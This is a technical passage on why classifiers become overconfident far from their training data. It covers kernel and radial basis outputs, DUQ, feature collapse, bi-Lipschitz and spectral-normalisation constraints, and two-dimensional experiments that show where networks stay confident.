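
The difference appears even in one dimension, with two classes whose centroids are at −1 and +1 and with γ = 1. The table gives the score of the class at +1 as the input x moves to the right. In the first row, the weights for each class are 5 on its own kernel and 0 on the other.

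| Output | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax of weighted kernels | 0.993 | 0.863 | 0.523 | 0.500 |
| Kernel value alone | 1.000 | 0.368 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| Softmax of negative squared distances | 0.982 | 0.9997 | 0.99999 | 1.000 |

At x = 10, the larger kernel value is below 10⁻³⁵, but the other class's value is about 10¹⁷ times smaller. Dividing each value by the sum of the two therefore gives the class with the larger value a confidence very close to 1.

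Pineda-Arango and colleagues list the rejection of unknown classes as an advantage of radial basis networks, but their normalised Gaussian output lacks this property. They show an improvement in accuracy instead. With a small convolutional network and a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the Gaussian output reached 64.8% after a two-phase training procedure, against 60.9% for an ordinary softmax.

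When their inverse-distance kernel is divided by the total, the probabilities instead tend to 1/2 far from both centroids, because the ratio of the two distances approaches 1. With δ = 1 in the example above, the score is 0.83 at x = 1, 0.60 at x = 10 and 0.51 at x = 100. The kernel's heavy tail, a drawback in Theorem 3.2, helps here, although confidence falls slowly.

The normalised Gaussian is still overconfident far from the training data when each class has its own length scale. The squared norms no longer cancel, and the logit of the class with the widest kernel falls most slowly, so that class's probability tends to one in every direction. With two classes, the classifier assigns points inside a ball to the class with the narrower kernel and all points outside it to the other class.

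### A constant for "none of these"

"Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition", the paper that introduced LeNet-5, describes a training loss that contains a remedy. Each of the network's output units computes the squared distance between 84 features and a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, which forms a stylised 7 by 12 bitmap of a character. The loss adds a positive constant to the sum of the classes' exponentials to represent a background class of "rubbish". When the features are far from every pattern, the exponentials are close to zero, so the rubbish class takes nearly all the probability.

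In the example with two centroids, adding exp(−3), or about 0.05, to the total changes the third row of the table to 0.936, 0.881, 0.269 and 0.000. This bounds the region but barely changes the score near the centroid. *Deep-RBF Networks for Anomaly Detection in Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) likewise defines a rejection class for outputs based on squared distances.

This remedy is closely related to the method of Rashid and colleagues, which adds an extra class with a logit that grows with the squared features. Adding γ‖z‖² to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. The ordinary classes then have logits linear in z, while the rubbish class has a logit equal to a constant plus γ‖z‖², which exceeds all the others when ‖z‖ is large enough.

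### Stacked kernel layers

Kernel values that shrink to zero far from the training data are safe as final scores, but another layer can map those near-zero values to a confident prediction. Khanna, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, study networks in which each layer computes kernels of the previous layer's output. They train the final layer as a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class, so that the network can reject every class.

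Training nevertheless tended to place centroids near every class but one. The earlier layers mapped inputs of the remaining class to the zero vector, and a late layer detected them with a centroid at zero. The network classified the training data correctly this way, but it also mapped inputs far from all the data to zero, and so assigned them to the remaining class with high confidence.

Khanna and colleagues fix this by passing a factor from layer to layer. At each layer, the factor is roughly its previous value times the layer's largest kernel value, and it multiplies the next layer's kernels. An input that is far from every centroid in one layer therefore keeps a score near zero in all later layers. At first this did not work, because training produced at least one very wide kernel per layer, whose value stayed near one even at large distances. They then multiplied each kernel by a number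 that shrinks as the kernel widens.

The factor alone brings every final score to zero in the limit, because even a very wide kernel eventually decays to zero. Without the width penalty, though, the scores might get close to zero only at distances too large to be useful, much as a small γ increases the distance in Theorem 3.2.

### Early work on closed regions

Chemical engineers had met this problem decades earlier, because a classifier that diagnoses faults in an industrial plant may receive sensor readings from a fault nobody anticipated. Leonard and Kramer (1991), in *Radial basis function networks for classifying process faults*, observed that standard training gave the usual networks of the time, which had S-shaped (sigmoid) units, no way to recognise regions outside the known classes. A radial basis network could signal a possible new class while still naming the most plausible known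 one.

Kramer (1992), in *Fault Detection & Diagnosis Using Neural Network Approaches*, illustrated this with three classes, two inputs and 30 training examples per class. One check flagged an input as novel if its class outputs did not sum to one. It caught some of the regions without training data for the sigmoid network but none for the Gaussian network, whose outputs summed to about one everywhere. Kramer therefore flagged an input as novel when the largest kernel value in the Gaussian network was below a cutoff such as 0.5. Elliptical kernels, shaped to follow the local spread of the data, worked even better than round ones.

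Gori and Scarselli (1998) formalized the objection to sigmoid networks in *Are multilayer perceptrons adequate for pattern recognition and verification?* Verification means deciding whether an input belongs to one claimed class, such as whether a signature is genuine. They proved that a sigmoid network with no more hidden units than inputs always has an open boundary.

The case of one hidden layer and one output shows why. If the hidden units' weight vectors are linearly independent, some direction raises the sum of every unit with a positive output weight and lowers the sum of every unit with a negative one. Moving an accepted input in this direction never lowers the output, so the network accepts the input however far it moves. If the weight vectors are dependent, some direction leaves all the sums unchanged, and the accepted region is again unbounded.

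With more hidden units the boundary can close, just as three lines can enclose a triangle in the plane. But Gori and Scarselli proved that determining whether a given network's boundary is closed is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network. They concluded that such networks are not adequate where rejection has to be reliable.

Under Theorem 3.1, a ReLU classifier becomes certain of some class far from the training data. A closed boundary is consistent with this because one of the two answers in verification is "reject", and certainty about that answer is harmless.

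### Distance guarantees for other models

Hein and colleagues called it a very important open problem to obtain a result like Theorem 3.2 for neural networks. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtained one by leaving the ReLU network in place and mixing its probabilities with equal ones:

p(class k) = (q(k)·D_in + λ·D_out/K) / (D_in + λ·D_out)

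Here q(k) is the network's softmax probability. D_in and D_out are densities built from Gaussian kernels, with D_in fitted to the training data and D_out to a broad collection of other images. The constant λ reflects how common unfamiliar inputs are expected to be, and is 1 in the experiments.

The proof requires every kernel in D_out to be wider than every kernel in D_in. Both densities approach zero far from the data, but D_in does so faster, so the probabilities tend to 1/K even where q(k) tends to one. The same effect makes the class with the widest kernel the most probable in a normalised Gaussian output, but here the widest kernels model the unfamiliar inputs.

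For example, suppose there are ten classes and a one-dimensional input, and each density is one kernel centred at zero, with length scales of 1 for D_in and 2 for D_out. Even if the network is completely certain, the mixed confidence is at most 0.70 at zero, 0.38 at x = 2 and 0.10 at x = 4. With many input dimensions, the maximum confidence near the training data can be close to one, because a narrow density in many dimensions is far higher at its centre than a wide one.

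Meinke and Hein also give an explicit distance for the guarantee and an upper bound on the confidence anywhere in a ball around a chosen input. The mixing never changes which class ranks first. Because the densities use distances between inputs directly, the guarantee does not depend on the network's features.

A guarantee can also fail because of how a model combines distances. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2026) studies spline networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. An earlier method, DAREK, attaches an error bound to these networks' numerical predictions. The bound should grow with the distance from selected training inputs, called knots.

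DAREK computes an error for each coordinate separately and adds the errors. The interpolation part of the bound is therefore zero wherever every coordinate matches a knot's coordinate, even if the matches come from different knots. With knots at (−1, 0) and (1, 2), it is also zero at (−1, 2) and (1, 0), where there may be no data. In n dimensions, m knots with distinct coordinates produce mⁿ such points, only m of which are knots.

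Ataei and colleagues keep the original bound in a small box around each real knot. Elsewhere they use the larger of that bound and a ramp proportional to the distance from the nearest real knot. They prove that, if the ramp is steep enough, the combined bound never decreases as a point moves away from a knot. In a two-dimensional test of a one-layer network, the share of sampled points where uncertainty rose moving away from the nearest knot increased from 84.3% to 99.5%. For a task with 100 inputs derived from photographs of faces, it increased from 96.3% to 99.9%. The combined bound remains valid but may be loose, and the analysis covers only the first layer.

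Gaussian kernels avoid these false zeros because the kernel exp(−γ‖x − x(l)‖²) is a product with one factor per coordinate, all computed from the same training input x(l). A large difference in any one coordinate makes the product small, so an input cannot appear familiar by matching one training input in its first coordinate and another in its second.

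## Kernel outputs on learned features: what the proofs leave open

Theorem 3.2 and Meinke and Hein's guarantee both use distance between the inputs themselves. This distance is a poor guide to how similar two images are, because an image can be further from a copy of itself shifted by a few pixels than from an image of something else. Kernel classifiers for images therefore measure distance between learned features, which leaves them open to feature collapse, where an input unlike the training data is mapped to features like those of the training data.

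### How DUQ works

The standard design is DUQ, by van Amersfoort and colleagues. For CIFAR-10, its feature extractor is an 18-layer network that turns the 3,072 numbers in a picture (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) into 512 features. If W_c is the matrix of class c and e_c its centroid, the score of the class is

K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / 2nσ²)

Here f(x) is the feature vector and n is the number of coordinates in e_c. The separate matrices let the model ignore a feature for one class while using it for another.

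Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The loss for one picture is

−log K(true class) − Σ log(1 − K_c)

where the sum runs over the other classes. If the true class scores 0.8 and two others score 0.1 and 0.05, the loss is 0.22 + 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.38. The logarithm undoes the exponential in the first term, leaving the squared distance divided by 2nσ². A picture far from its centroid therefore still gets a strong pull towards it, even though the kernel itself is almost flat there. Van Amersfoort and colleagues credit this loss with removing the vanishing gradients that had made older radial basis networks hard to train.

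Each centroid is a moving average of W_c f(x) over the training pictures of its class, and gradient descent does not adjust it. After every batch, the old average keeps a weight between 0.99 and 0.999, and the new pictures account for the rest. At 0.999, the influence of a batch halves after about 700 further batches. This slow update and a penalty on large network weights stop the centroids from drifting indefinitely.

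### What happens along a ray

Multiply an input x by a growing factor α, as in Theorem 3.1. A ReLU feature extractor eventually enters its last linear region, where f(αx) = α·Vx + a. The vector that determines the score of class c is then

W_c f(αx) − e_c = α·W_cVx + (W_c a − e_c)

If W_cVx is not zero, the length of this vector grows in proportion to α and K_c tends to zero, whereas the same linear growth pushes softmax confidence towards one. If W_cVx is zero, K_c eventually becomes constant, at a value that can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

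In *Natural Posterior Network*, Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021) proved a theorem of this kind for a related classifier. The classifier fits one probability density to the features of all the training data and uses the density at a new input's features as the amount of evidence for its prediction. With little evidence, it falls back on a default such as equal probabilities. By their Theorem 1, the density tends to zero along almost every ray if its derivatives are bounded and the rows of V are linearly independent in every region. A separate lemma covers mixtures of Gaussians, the case closest to DUQ.

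For Gaussians, the condition on the rows is stricter than necessary. A nonzero matrix V sends only a proper subspace of directions to zero, which has no volume. For DUQ, it is therefore enough that W_cV is nonzero for every class in every region that extends to infinity.

Charpentier and colleagues say that if the rows of V are independent, V sends no direction to zero. That is true only when there are as many features as input dimensions. With 3,072 input dimensions and 512 features, V sends at least 2,560 independent directions to zero. The theorem still holds because these directions have no volume, but along nearby directions the score can stay high over a long distance.

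### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

The theorem applies to one ray at a time and does not bound the set of accepted inputs. Three small calculations, not taken from published experiments, show how large that set can be. They all use the kernel exp(−distance²/2) with a single feature and no class matrix.

Suppose first that the feature is x₁ and the centroid is 1. The input (1, 1000) then lies at distance zero from the centroid and scores 1, the maximum, although x₂ may never have exceeded 3 in the training data. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier accepts every point whose x₁ is between −0.18 and 2.18, an infinite strip. This satisfies the condition of Charpentier and colleagues, since V = (1, 0) has a single nonzero row. Their conclusion also holds, because every ray that is not vertical eventually leaves the strip, but the ray through (1, 1000) does not leave it until about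 2,200 units from the origin.

If the feature is max(0, x₁) and the centroid is 0, every point with a negative x₁ has the feature 0 and scores 1. The classifier therefore accepts a half-plane, and the confidence never falls along half of all rays. V is zero in that half-plane, so the theorem does not apply. Charpentier and colleagues consider their condition realistic for trained networks whose output is not constant, much as Hein and colleagues do for theirs. But Khanna and colleagues found that training tended to map one class to the zero vector, which is the same pattern. DUQ's class matrices can also produce it. If class c uses only features that are zero throughout some region, W_cV is zero there even when V is not.

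The share of far inputs that collapse depends on the number of dimensions. Take the feature x₁ again, with the centroid at 0 and training data within a few units of the origin. In two dimensions, only about 1% of the points at distance 55 have x₁ within 1 of zero. In 3,072 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point at that distance typically has a size of about 55/√3,072, or 0.99, so about two thirds of such points have x₁ within 1 of zero and score above 0.6. Collapse can therefore affect most far inputs. At distance 550, the share is still 8%.

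Fewer far inputs collapse when the features preserve more independent directions of the input. For example, an extractor that copied 512 of the 3,072 coordinates would leave a typical point about 22 units from the centroid instead of 55, which is still far enough for rejection unless the length scale is large.

If two inputs have identical features, no output layer can tell them apart, because every function of those features gives both inputs the same score. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) makes this point about a wide range of detectors, including distances scaled by the features' covariance and disagreement among several output layers.

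### Why training rewards collapse

The first term of DUQ's loss reaches zero only when every training picture of a class lands exactly on the centroid. Pictures of cars differ in colour, position and background, so the extractor lowers the loss by removing those differences. An unfamiliar picture that differs from cars mainly in these ways will also land near the centroid. The loss has no term for inputs outside the training data to prevent this. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that DUQ needed an additional constraint on CIFAR-10 because pictures within its classes vary widely.

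Training also discards anything that does not help predict the label. The input (1, 1000) comes from an example in the DUQ paper, where both coordinates follow a standard normal distribution and the label is the sign of x₁, apart from occasional errors. The best classifier ignores x₂. Whether it should also reject an extreme x₂ depends on what x₂ measures. An extreme medical measurement deserves attention, but the classifier is right to ignore an extreme temperature on a distant planet. The training data are the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether the input should be rejected.

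Charpentier and colleagues accept this limitation. They expect their method to miss a change of colour if its task is to classify shapes, and they consider a task-dependent definition of "unfamiliar" reasonable in practice. They have reason to avoid raw inputs, since earlier studies had found that densities fitted directly to pixels were unsuitable for detecting OOD pictures. But features have to discard some variation to be useful, and a rejector that uses only the features cannot detect changes in whatever they discarded.

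With some output layers, the training objective also favors collapsing features. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies deep kernel learning, which places a Gaussian process on learned features. A Gaussian process predicts from the kernel values between a new input and the training inputs, and becomes more uncertain as those values shrink. The training objective includes a complexity penalty, the log determinant of a matrix that holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, with a noise variance added to the diagonal.

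With two training inputs, a kernel value of k between them and a noise variance of 0.1, the determinant is 1.1² − k². It is 1.21 when the features are far apart and 0.21 when they coincide. A smaller determinant improves the objective, so the extractor can still improve it by moving features together once the predictions fit the data. In a two-dimensional example, an unconstrained extractor mapped the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from both classes was mapped to the same place as class data.

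### Limiting how much distances shrink

Rejection would follow from a limit on how much the extractor can shrink distances. Let g(x) = W_c f(x), and suppose that for some L above zero

‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≥ L‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y. Let r be the distance from a new input to the nearest training input of class c, and let ρ be the largest distance from the centroid to the features of any training input of that class.

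The new input's features are at least Lr away from those of its nearest training input, which in turn are at most ρ from the centroid. By the triangle inequality, the new features are at least Lr − ρ from the centroid. Whenever Lr exceeds ρ, it follows that

K_c ≤ exp(−(Lr − ρ)² / 2σ²)

In DUQ, σ√n replaces σ because the kernel averages over n coordinates. Unlike the result about rays, this bound covers every direction and gives a specific distance beyond which the score must be low. With σ = ρ = 1 and L = 0.5, the score is below 0.5 once r exceeds 4.4, and at r = 10 it is at most about 0.0003. Halving L doubles the distance for a score of 0.5 to about 8.7.

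The same inequality limits how tightly a class's features can cluster. If two training inputs of the class are a distance D apart, their features are at least LD apart. Both features lie within ρ of the centroid, so ρ is at least LD/2. The bound therefore takes effect only when r exceeds half the greatest distance between training inputs of the class. This threshold can be large for a class of pictures whose pixels differ widely.

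A useful classifier also needs an upper limit on how much the extractor stretches distances, so that it does not reject familiar inputs after a trivial change. If the extractor stretches them by at most a factor U, the score is at least exp(−(Ur + ρ)²/2σ²). A map that obeys both the upper and lower limits is bi-Lipschitz. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) similarly explains that the upper limit stops the features from reacting to meaningless pixel noise and the lower limit prevents collapse.

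Liu and colleagues derive this condition from a worst-case argument. Outside the region that the training data cover, the true labels could be anything, so the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss gives every class the same probability. To make that prediction only outside the region, a model has to estimate whether an input lies inside it, and they conclude that the model must respond to the input's distance from the training data. They mean a distance suited to the data, such as the difference in meaning between two sentences. But the constraints that engineers impose on networks control ordinary distance between raw inputs, so even a network that met them exactly could preserve the wrong kind of distance.

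### Why fewer features cannot satisfy the bound everywhere

Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, proved that no map from n dimensions to fewer than n can be bi-Lipschitz. A bi-Lipschitz map limits how much distances can shrink, so different inputs always have different features. Brouwer proved that if a continuous map from n-dimensional space to itself never sends two points to the same place, its image contains a small ball around each of its points. Adding zeros to the output of a continuous extractor with fewer than n features gives a map from n-dimensional space to itself, but its image lies in a flat subspace, which contains no such ball. Two different inputs must therefore share the same features.

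With two inputs and one continuous feature, every circle of radius R has a pair of opposite points with the same feature value, even though they are 2R apart. This is because the difference between the feature at a point and the feature at the opposite point changes sign after half a turn round the circle, so it must be zero somewhere along the way. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem extends this result to any continuous extractor with fewer features than inputs, so every such extractor has collapsed pairs at every distance.

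Smith and colleagues also describe how to move between such pairs. At a typical input, a network with 3,072 inputs and 512 features has at least 2,560 independent directions in which a tiny step leaves the features unchanged to first order. Many such steps can carry the input a long way. The total change in the features is roughly proportional to the step size, so smaller steps can make it arbitrarily small.

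The impossibility result applies to the whole input space. An extractor could still preserve distances among ordinary photographs if they occupy a low-dimensional part of pixel space. That would help a rejector with unfamiliar photographs, but it may also receive sensor faults, noise or deliberately altered pictures, which may lie outside that part.

Keeping the raw input among the features avoids Smith and colleagues' theorem. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026), which is about predicting numbers, optionally appends x to f(x). Distances between the combined vectors are never smaller than distances between inputs, so L is at least 1. The disadvantage is that the kernel again depends on pixel distance, which learned features were meant to replace. The paper also assumes that constraining the network's weights makes the extractor bi-Lipschitz for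 all inputs, which the theorem rules out whenever there are fewer features than input dimensions.

### DUQ's gradient penalty

DUQ tries to prevent collapse by adding a term to the training loss:

λ·(‖gradient of Σ K_c‖² − 1)²

The gradient is taken with respect to the input, the sum covers all the classes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term is smallest when the gradient has length 1. A one-sided version penalises only gradients longer than 1. A constant function incurs no penalty, so this version does not prevent collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found they needed the two-sided version.

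They call their explanation of why it works "speculative" and admit that collapse remains mathematically possible. The penalty controls a single gradient, so it doesn't constrain sensitivity in directions perpendicular to that gradient, of which a CIFAR-10 image has 3,071. In the strip example, the gradient can have length 1 at a training input even though the classifier's output does not depend on x₂.

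The shape of the kernel creates two further difficulties. First, a Gaussian kernel is flat at its peak, so if a training picture's features lie exactly on their centroid and far from all other centroids, the gradient is close to zero and the penalty is close to λ. The main loss pulls features onto the centroid while the penalty pushes them off it. Second, the kernel is also flat far from the centroid, so a network that correctly rejects a distant input has almost no gradient there. A gradient length of 1 is therefore the wrong target for distant inputs, and the penalty can only influence them indirectly, through what the extractor learns near the training data.

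Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tried the more direct approach of penalising the features themselves. Computing the full matrix of derivatives of 512 features takes a lot of computation, so they estimated its size from random projections. The estimates were too noisy to give consistent results on larger datasets. Even the simpler penalty raised the time for one pass through the CIFAR-10 training data from 27 to 103 seconds.

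They also tried feature extractors with invertible layers, which never give two different inputs the same features. This worked in two dimensions, but on images they could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates. Such networks cannot reduce the number of dimensions, so they use a lot of memory. Invertibility alone also does not guarantee a positive L. The function x/(1 + |x|) is invertible, but it maps all numbers into the interval from −1 to 1, so the outputs for 1,000 and 2,000 are only 0.0005 apart.

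### Residual connections and spectral normalisation

Later methods mostly use a different constraint, which relies on residual connections. A residual block adds its input to the output of a few layers, so h(x) = x + g(x). Suppose that g stretches distances by no more than a factor α, with α below 1. Moving from x to y changes the first term by ‖x − y‖, and g can cancel at most α‖x − y‖ of that, so

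(1 − α)‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − y‖

Liu and colleagues state the result for a chain of blocks, where the factors multiply. The result requires the features to have as many dimensions as the input.

Spectral normalisation limits how much g can stretch distances. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. At each training step, the method estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen limit c, scales the matrix down so that its norm is c. ReLUs never increase distances, so g stretches them by at most the product of its layers' limits.

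In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) describe spectral normalisation as much faster and more stable to train than DUQ's gradient penalty. Their method fits one Gaussian per class to the features after training, so it depends on the feature extractor just as DUQ does. Liu and colleagues' method, SNGP, combines spectral normalisation with an approximate Gaussian process output.

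Even where the guarantee applies, it can be too weak to be useful. With 12 blocks and α = 0.5, the lower factor is 0.5¹², or about 0.00024. If ρ = σ = 1 as before, the kernel bound falls below 0.5 only at distances above 8,900. Two CIFAR-10 pictures with values between 0 and 1 are at most about 55 apart, so the bound stays above 0.5 for every valid picture. It could fall below 0.5 for some of them only if α were below about 0.24. This is the worst case, in which every block shrinks the same difference as much as it can. A trained network may shrink distances far less.

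In practice, networks usually break the conditions of the proof as well. Smith and colleagues report that earlier work typically set the limit on the spectral norm between 3 and 6, because larger limits gave better results. Once α reaches 1, a block can collapse completely. For example, if g(x) = −x, the block outputs zero for every input. But a very small limit pushes each block towards copying its input. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) describes the need to tune this limit carefully as an obstacle to using the method.

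Batch normalisation can also break the bound, because rescaling the features can stretch distances. SNGP applied spectral normalisation only to the convolutions. In the 2021 paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that batch normalisation layers in trained residual networks stretched distances by a factor of up to about 12, and that 95% of the channels had a factor above 1. They therefore extended the constraint to these layers. This limits how much the whole network can stretch distances, but it does not restore the lower limit when the blocks' limits are above 1.

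Researchers have described the guarantee with varying care. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), the first SNGP paper, left open whether the bi-Lipschitz condition explains the success of these methods. Liu and colleagues later called strict preservation of distance "both impossible and likely undesirable". The documentation of the software library *probly* (2026) describes spectrally normalised residual networks as approximately bi-Lipschitz. Gillis and Trappenberg cite evidence that the reliability of these single-network methods is sensitive to architecture and training choices.

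### Which distances survive downsampling

Smith and colleagues propose a narrower explanation of why the constraint might help. The usual ways of shrinking an image inside a network (downsampling) are equivalent to a full-size operation followed by dropping pixels, such as every second one. This loses fine detail (high frequencies) but can keep broad shapes and shading (low frequencies). If the residual blocks preserve low-frequency differences, these differences can survive the downsampling too.

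They prove that a block does so when α is below 1 and the difference between the two images is concentrated in the low frequencies. For a whole network, the differences between the intermediate feature maps must also be concentrated there. In networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small pictures of clothing, this condition held for 86% of the inputs but for only 18% to 54% of the intermediate maps, depending on the layer and the limit.

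The proof's conclusion sometimes held even when its condition was not met. With spectral normalisation limits below 1, Smith and colleagues found no violations of the conclusion on handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. With limits between 3 and 9, the conclusion failed in the first block for 31% to 45% of the digits tested, but they still found no violations on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 without any spectral normalisation had none either, so something other than the constraint preserved low-frequency distances there.

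## Experiments in two dimensions, where confidence can be seen everywhere

It is hard to check whether an image network collapses unfamiliar inputs, because nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the possible images. When a network takes only two numbers as input, a plot can show its confidence at every point around the training data. Most such experiments use the two-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points with one class in each. Almost any small network can separate the crescents, so methods differ mainly in their confidence away from them.

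### DUQ on two moons

Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DUQ on 1,000 of these points. The network had three layers of 20 ReLU units, centroids with 10 coordinates and a length scale of 0.3. With the two-sided gradient penalty, confidence was high on the crescents and low in the rest of the plot, including the gap between them. Without a penalty, or with the one-sided penalty, which only limits steep gradients, confident areas extended far from the crescents into empty space.

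A comparison ensemble of softmax networks with the same architecture was unsure only along a diagonal line between the crescents and confident everywhere else. Its members had learned nearly the same boundary, even though the penalty on large weights was omitted from training to encourage variety. Ulmer and Cinà's scores fail in this situation because averaging cannot lower the confidence where all the members agree.

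Each plot scales its colours separately, so the plots show the shape of the confident area but not whether two methods reach the same level of confidence. The DUQ plot also depends on the length scale σ, which had to be between 0.05 and 0.5 even though accuracy did not depend on it. For given features, changing σ alters every kernel value but not which centroid is nearest, so the predicted class stays the same. For example, a mean squared distance of 0.1 gives a kernel value of 0.57 when σ is 0.3 and 0.95 when σ is 1. Accuracy on this dataset therefore can't be used to choose how far the confident area should extend.

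A separate test used two overlapping Gaussian clusters. DUQ was less confident where they overlapped, as it should be for ambiguous inputs.

### Stricter limits on the extractor

In 2021, van Amersfoort and colleagues ran the two-moons test with a Gaussian process on learned features. With an ordinary feedforward extractor, the model was confident even far from the data. With residual connections and spectral normalisation, it was confident only near the crescents. The second extractor has both changes, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

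*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces DUQ's gradient penalty with an extractor that is bi-Lipschitz by construction. The distance between the features of two inputs is between α and α + β times the distance between the inputs. With α = 2 and β = 4, the confident area fitted the crescents more tightly than DUQ's, and the accuracy was 99.5%.

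With a stricter lower limit of α = 5, accuracy was between 50% and 54% for every β tested, which is close to guessing, and confidence was low almost everywhere. This is probably because the two ends of a crescent are about 2 units apart, so their features must be at least 10 apart, which makes it hard to gather the whole class around one centroid.

Training could also fail under looser limits. When β rose from 4 to 5 with α still at 2, average accuracy fell from 99.5% to 51.8%. The network could still represent every function it could under the tighter limits, so the drop must have come from the training process.

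Two extractors with the same limits on distortion can produce different confident areas. On the two moons dataset, *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) compares its own extractor with an SNGP extractor made of three residual blocks, with both held to the limits that three such blocks guarantee. As the allowed distortion increased, the paper's own network could fit its confident area very closely to the data. The paper concludes that its design can represent more functions than SNGP's within the same limits.

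The output layer can also lose its sensitivity to distance. SNGP approximates a Gaussian process with a finite number of random features, so its output is a linear model with finitely many weights. More training data reduce the uncertainty in those weights, and therefore in the predictions everywhere, including places without data. In a test with one input, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) left the interval from −3 to 3 without training data. SNGP's uncertainty there was high after training on 1,000 points, but after a million points it was no higher than where there were data. With their own method, which approximates the Gaussian process differently, uncertainty in the gap stayed high.

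### Why accuracy does not reveal collapse

In *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained two networks, each with two hidden layers of 17 units, on the two moons dataset. One also had a layer that compares the features with a set of learned reference points. Both reached about 99% accuracy. They then plotted the features just before the final layer along the two directions in which they varied most. The classes overlapped in the ordinary network's plot but were better separated in the other. They concluded that feature collapse cannot be detected from test accuracy alone.

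The experiment supports this conclusion less strongly than it seems to. The overlap is between two known classes, whereas feature collapse concerns unfamiliar inputs. In addition, the ordinary network has a linear final layer and 99% accuracy, so a flat boundary must separate nearly all the points of the two classes in the full feature space. Much of the overlap must therefore come from reducing 17 dimensions to two.

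The conclusion is correct, and the DUQ plots support it better. The weight of the gradient penalty made little difference to accuracy on two moons, but removing the penalty made the network confident far from the data. Test points come from the same crescents as the training points, so accuracy on them doesn't show how the network behaves in the rest of the plane.

### A class represented by zero

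Khanna and colleagues tested stacked kernel layers on a four-class version of the dataset, made by adding a shifted copy of the two crescents. This version had 1,000 training points. The network had 50 centroids in each of its first two layers and one centroid per class in the third. The first layer took the two inputs directly, without a separate feature extractor.

The plot shows the failure described earlier, in which training represents one class by the zero vector and distant inputs map to the same vector. The network labelled the crescents correctly, but it confidently assigned inputs far from all four crescents to the class represented by zero. The confident areas around the other crescents were also too wide.

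Their repair, the "depression mechanism", passes a number d from each layer to the next. It starts at 1, and each layer updates it as follows:

new d = largest kernel value × min(1.05 × old d, 1)

Each layer also multiplies all its kernel values by min(1.05 × old d, 1) before using them. Suppose the largest kernel value for a distant input is 0.01 in the first layer, so that d becomes 0.01. The first layer's output is near zero, so a centroid at zero in the second layer may give a kernel value of 1. The factor reduces this to 0.0105, which is also the new d. In the last layer, even a perfect match then scores only about 0.011.

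Kernel values fall little for a familiar input. If its largest kernel value is 0.96, then 1.05 × 0.96 is more than 1, so the next layer's kernel values are unchanged. The constant 1.05 keeps small shortfalls from building up over several layers. A class that training mapped to zero would now score badly too, which pushes training towards placing centroids near every class.

The mechanism also needs a penalty on wide kernels, which took two attempts. Khanna and colleagues write each kernel as exp(−β·distance²), where a small β means a wide kernel. They first multiplied this by β, but training became unstable. They then multiplied it instead by β divided by its initial value, a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks only if the kernel widens. If β falls from 1 to 0.0001, the kernel value at distance 20 is 0.96, but this factor reduces it to about 0.0001.

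With both changes, the network was confident only near the crescents and classified more than 99.5% of the training and test points correctly. However, d is a product of numbers that are mostly below 1, so the gradients used in training shrink as layers are added, and Khanna and colleagues therefore avoided very deep stacks. The mechanism also measures distance only from the input of the first kernel layer onwards. If that input comes from a feature extractor that has already collapsed, d stays high and the network accepts the unfamiliar input.

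### Do low dimensions mislead?

Pearce and colleagues accept that a small softmax network is overconfident in such plots, but argue that this happens because the task is so simple. With two inputs, there are no complex patterns to extract, so the final features are little more than a transformed version of the inputs. Many of the distant points in a plot are also magnified training points, the case that Theorem 3.1 covers. They question whether a digit with brighter pixels should count as unfamiliar, and point out that images, text and audio have bounded input ranges.

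On this account, a deep image network filters for the patterns that distinguish its training classes. An unfamiliar picture seldom contains those patterns in a familiar combination, so its features tend to be small or unusual, which usually lowers softmax confidence. For example, a convolutional network trained on three classes of digits mapped pictures of clothing to the low-confidence part of its feature space.

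They also tried something close to a full plot for images. They trained a network on black-and-white digits of 9 by 9 pixels, a format with 2⁸¹ possible pictures, and ran it on more than 100 million (2²⁷) random ones. The pictures with the highest confidence for each class looked noisy but had features that resembled those of the right digit. This supports the filtering account, although the sample covers only about one possible picture in 18 million billion. The ranking also does not show whether confidence in the top pictures was low enough to reject them.

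The objection is convincing for magnified pictures but weaker for dates, laboratory measurements and other inputs without a natural upper limit. Extreme values of these can occur, and a model that uses them may have only a few inputs.

The successes of kernel outputs in two dimensions may also not carry over to images. On two moons, DUQ maps each two-dimensional input to 10 coordinates per class, which is enough to preserve distances. On CIFAR-10 it has fewer features than input dimensions, so it cannot preserve them. Its gradient penalty also leaves only one direction unconstrained at each point in the plane, compared with thousands for an image.

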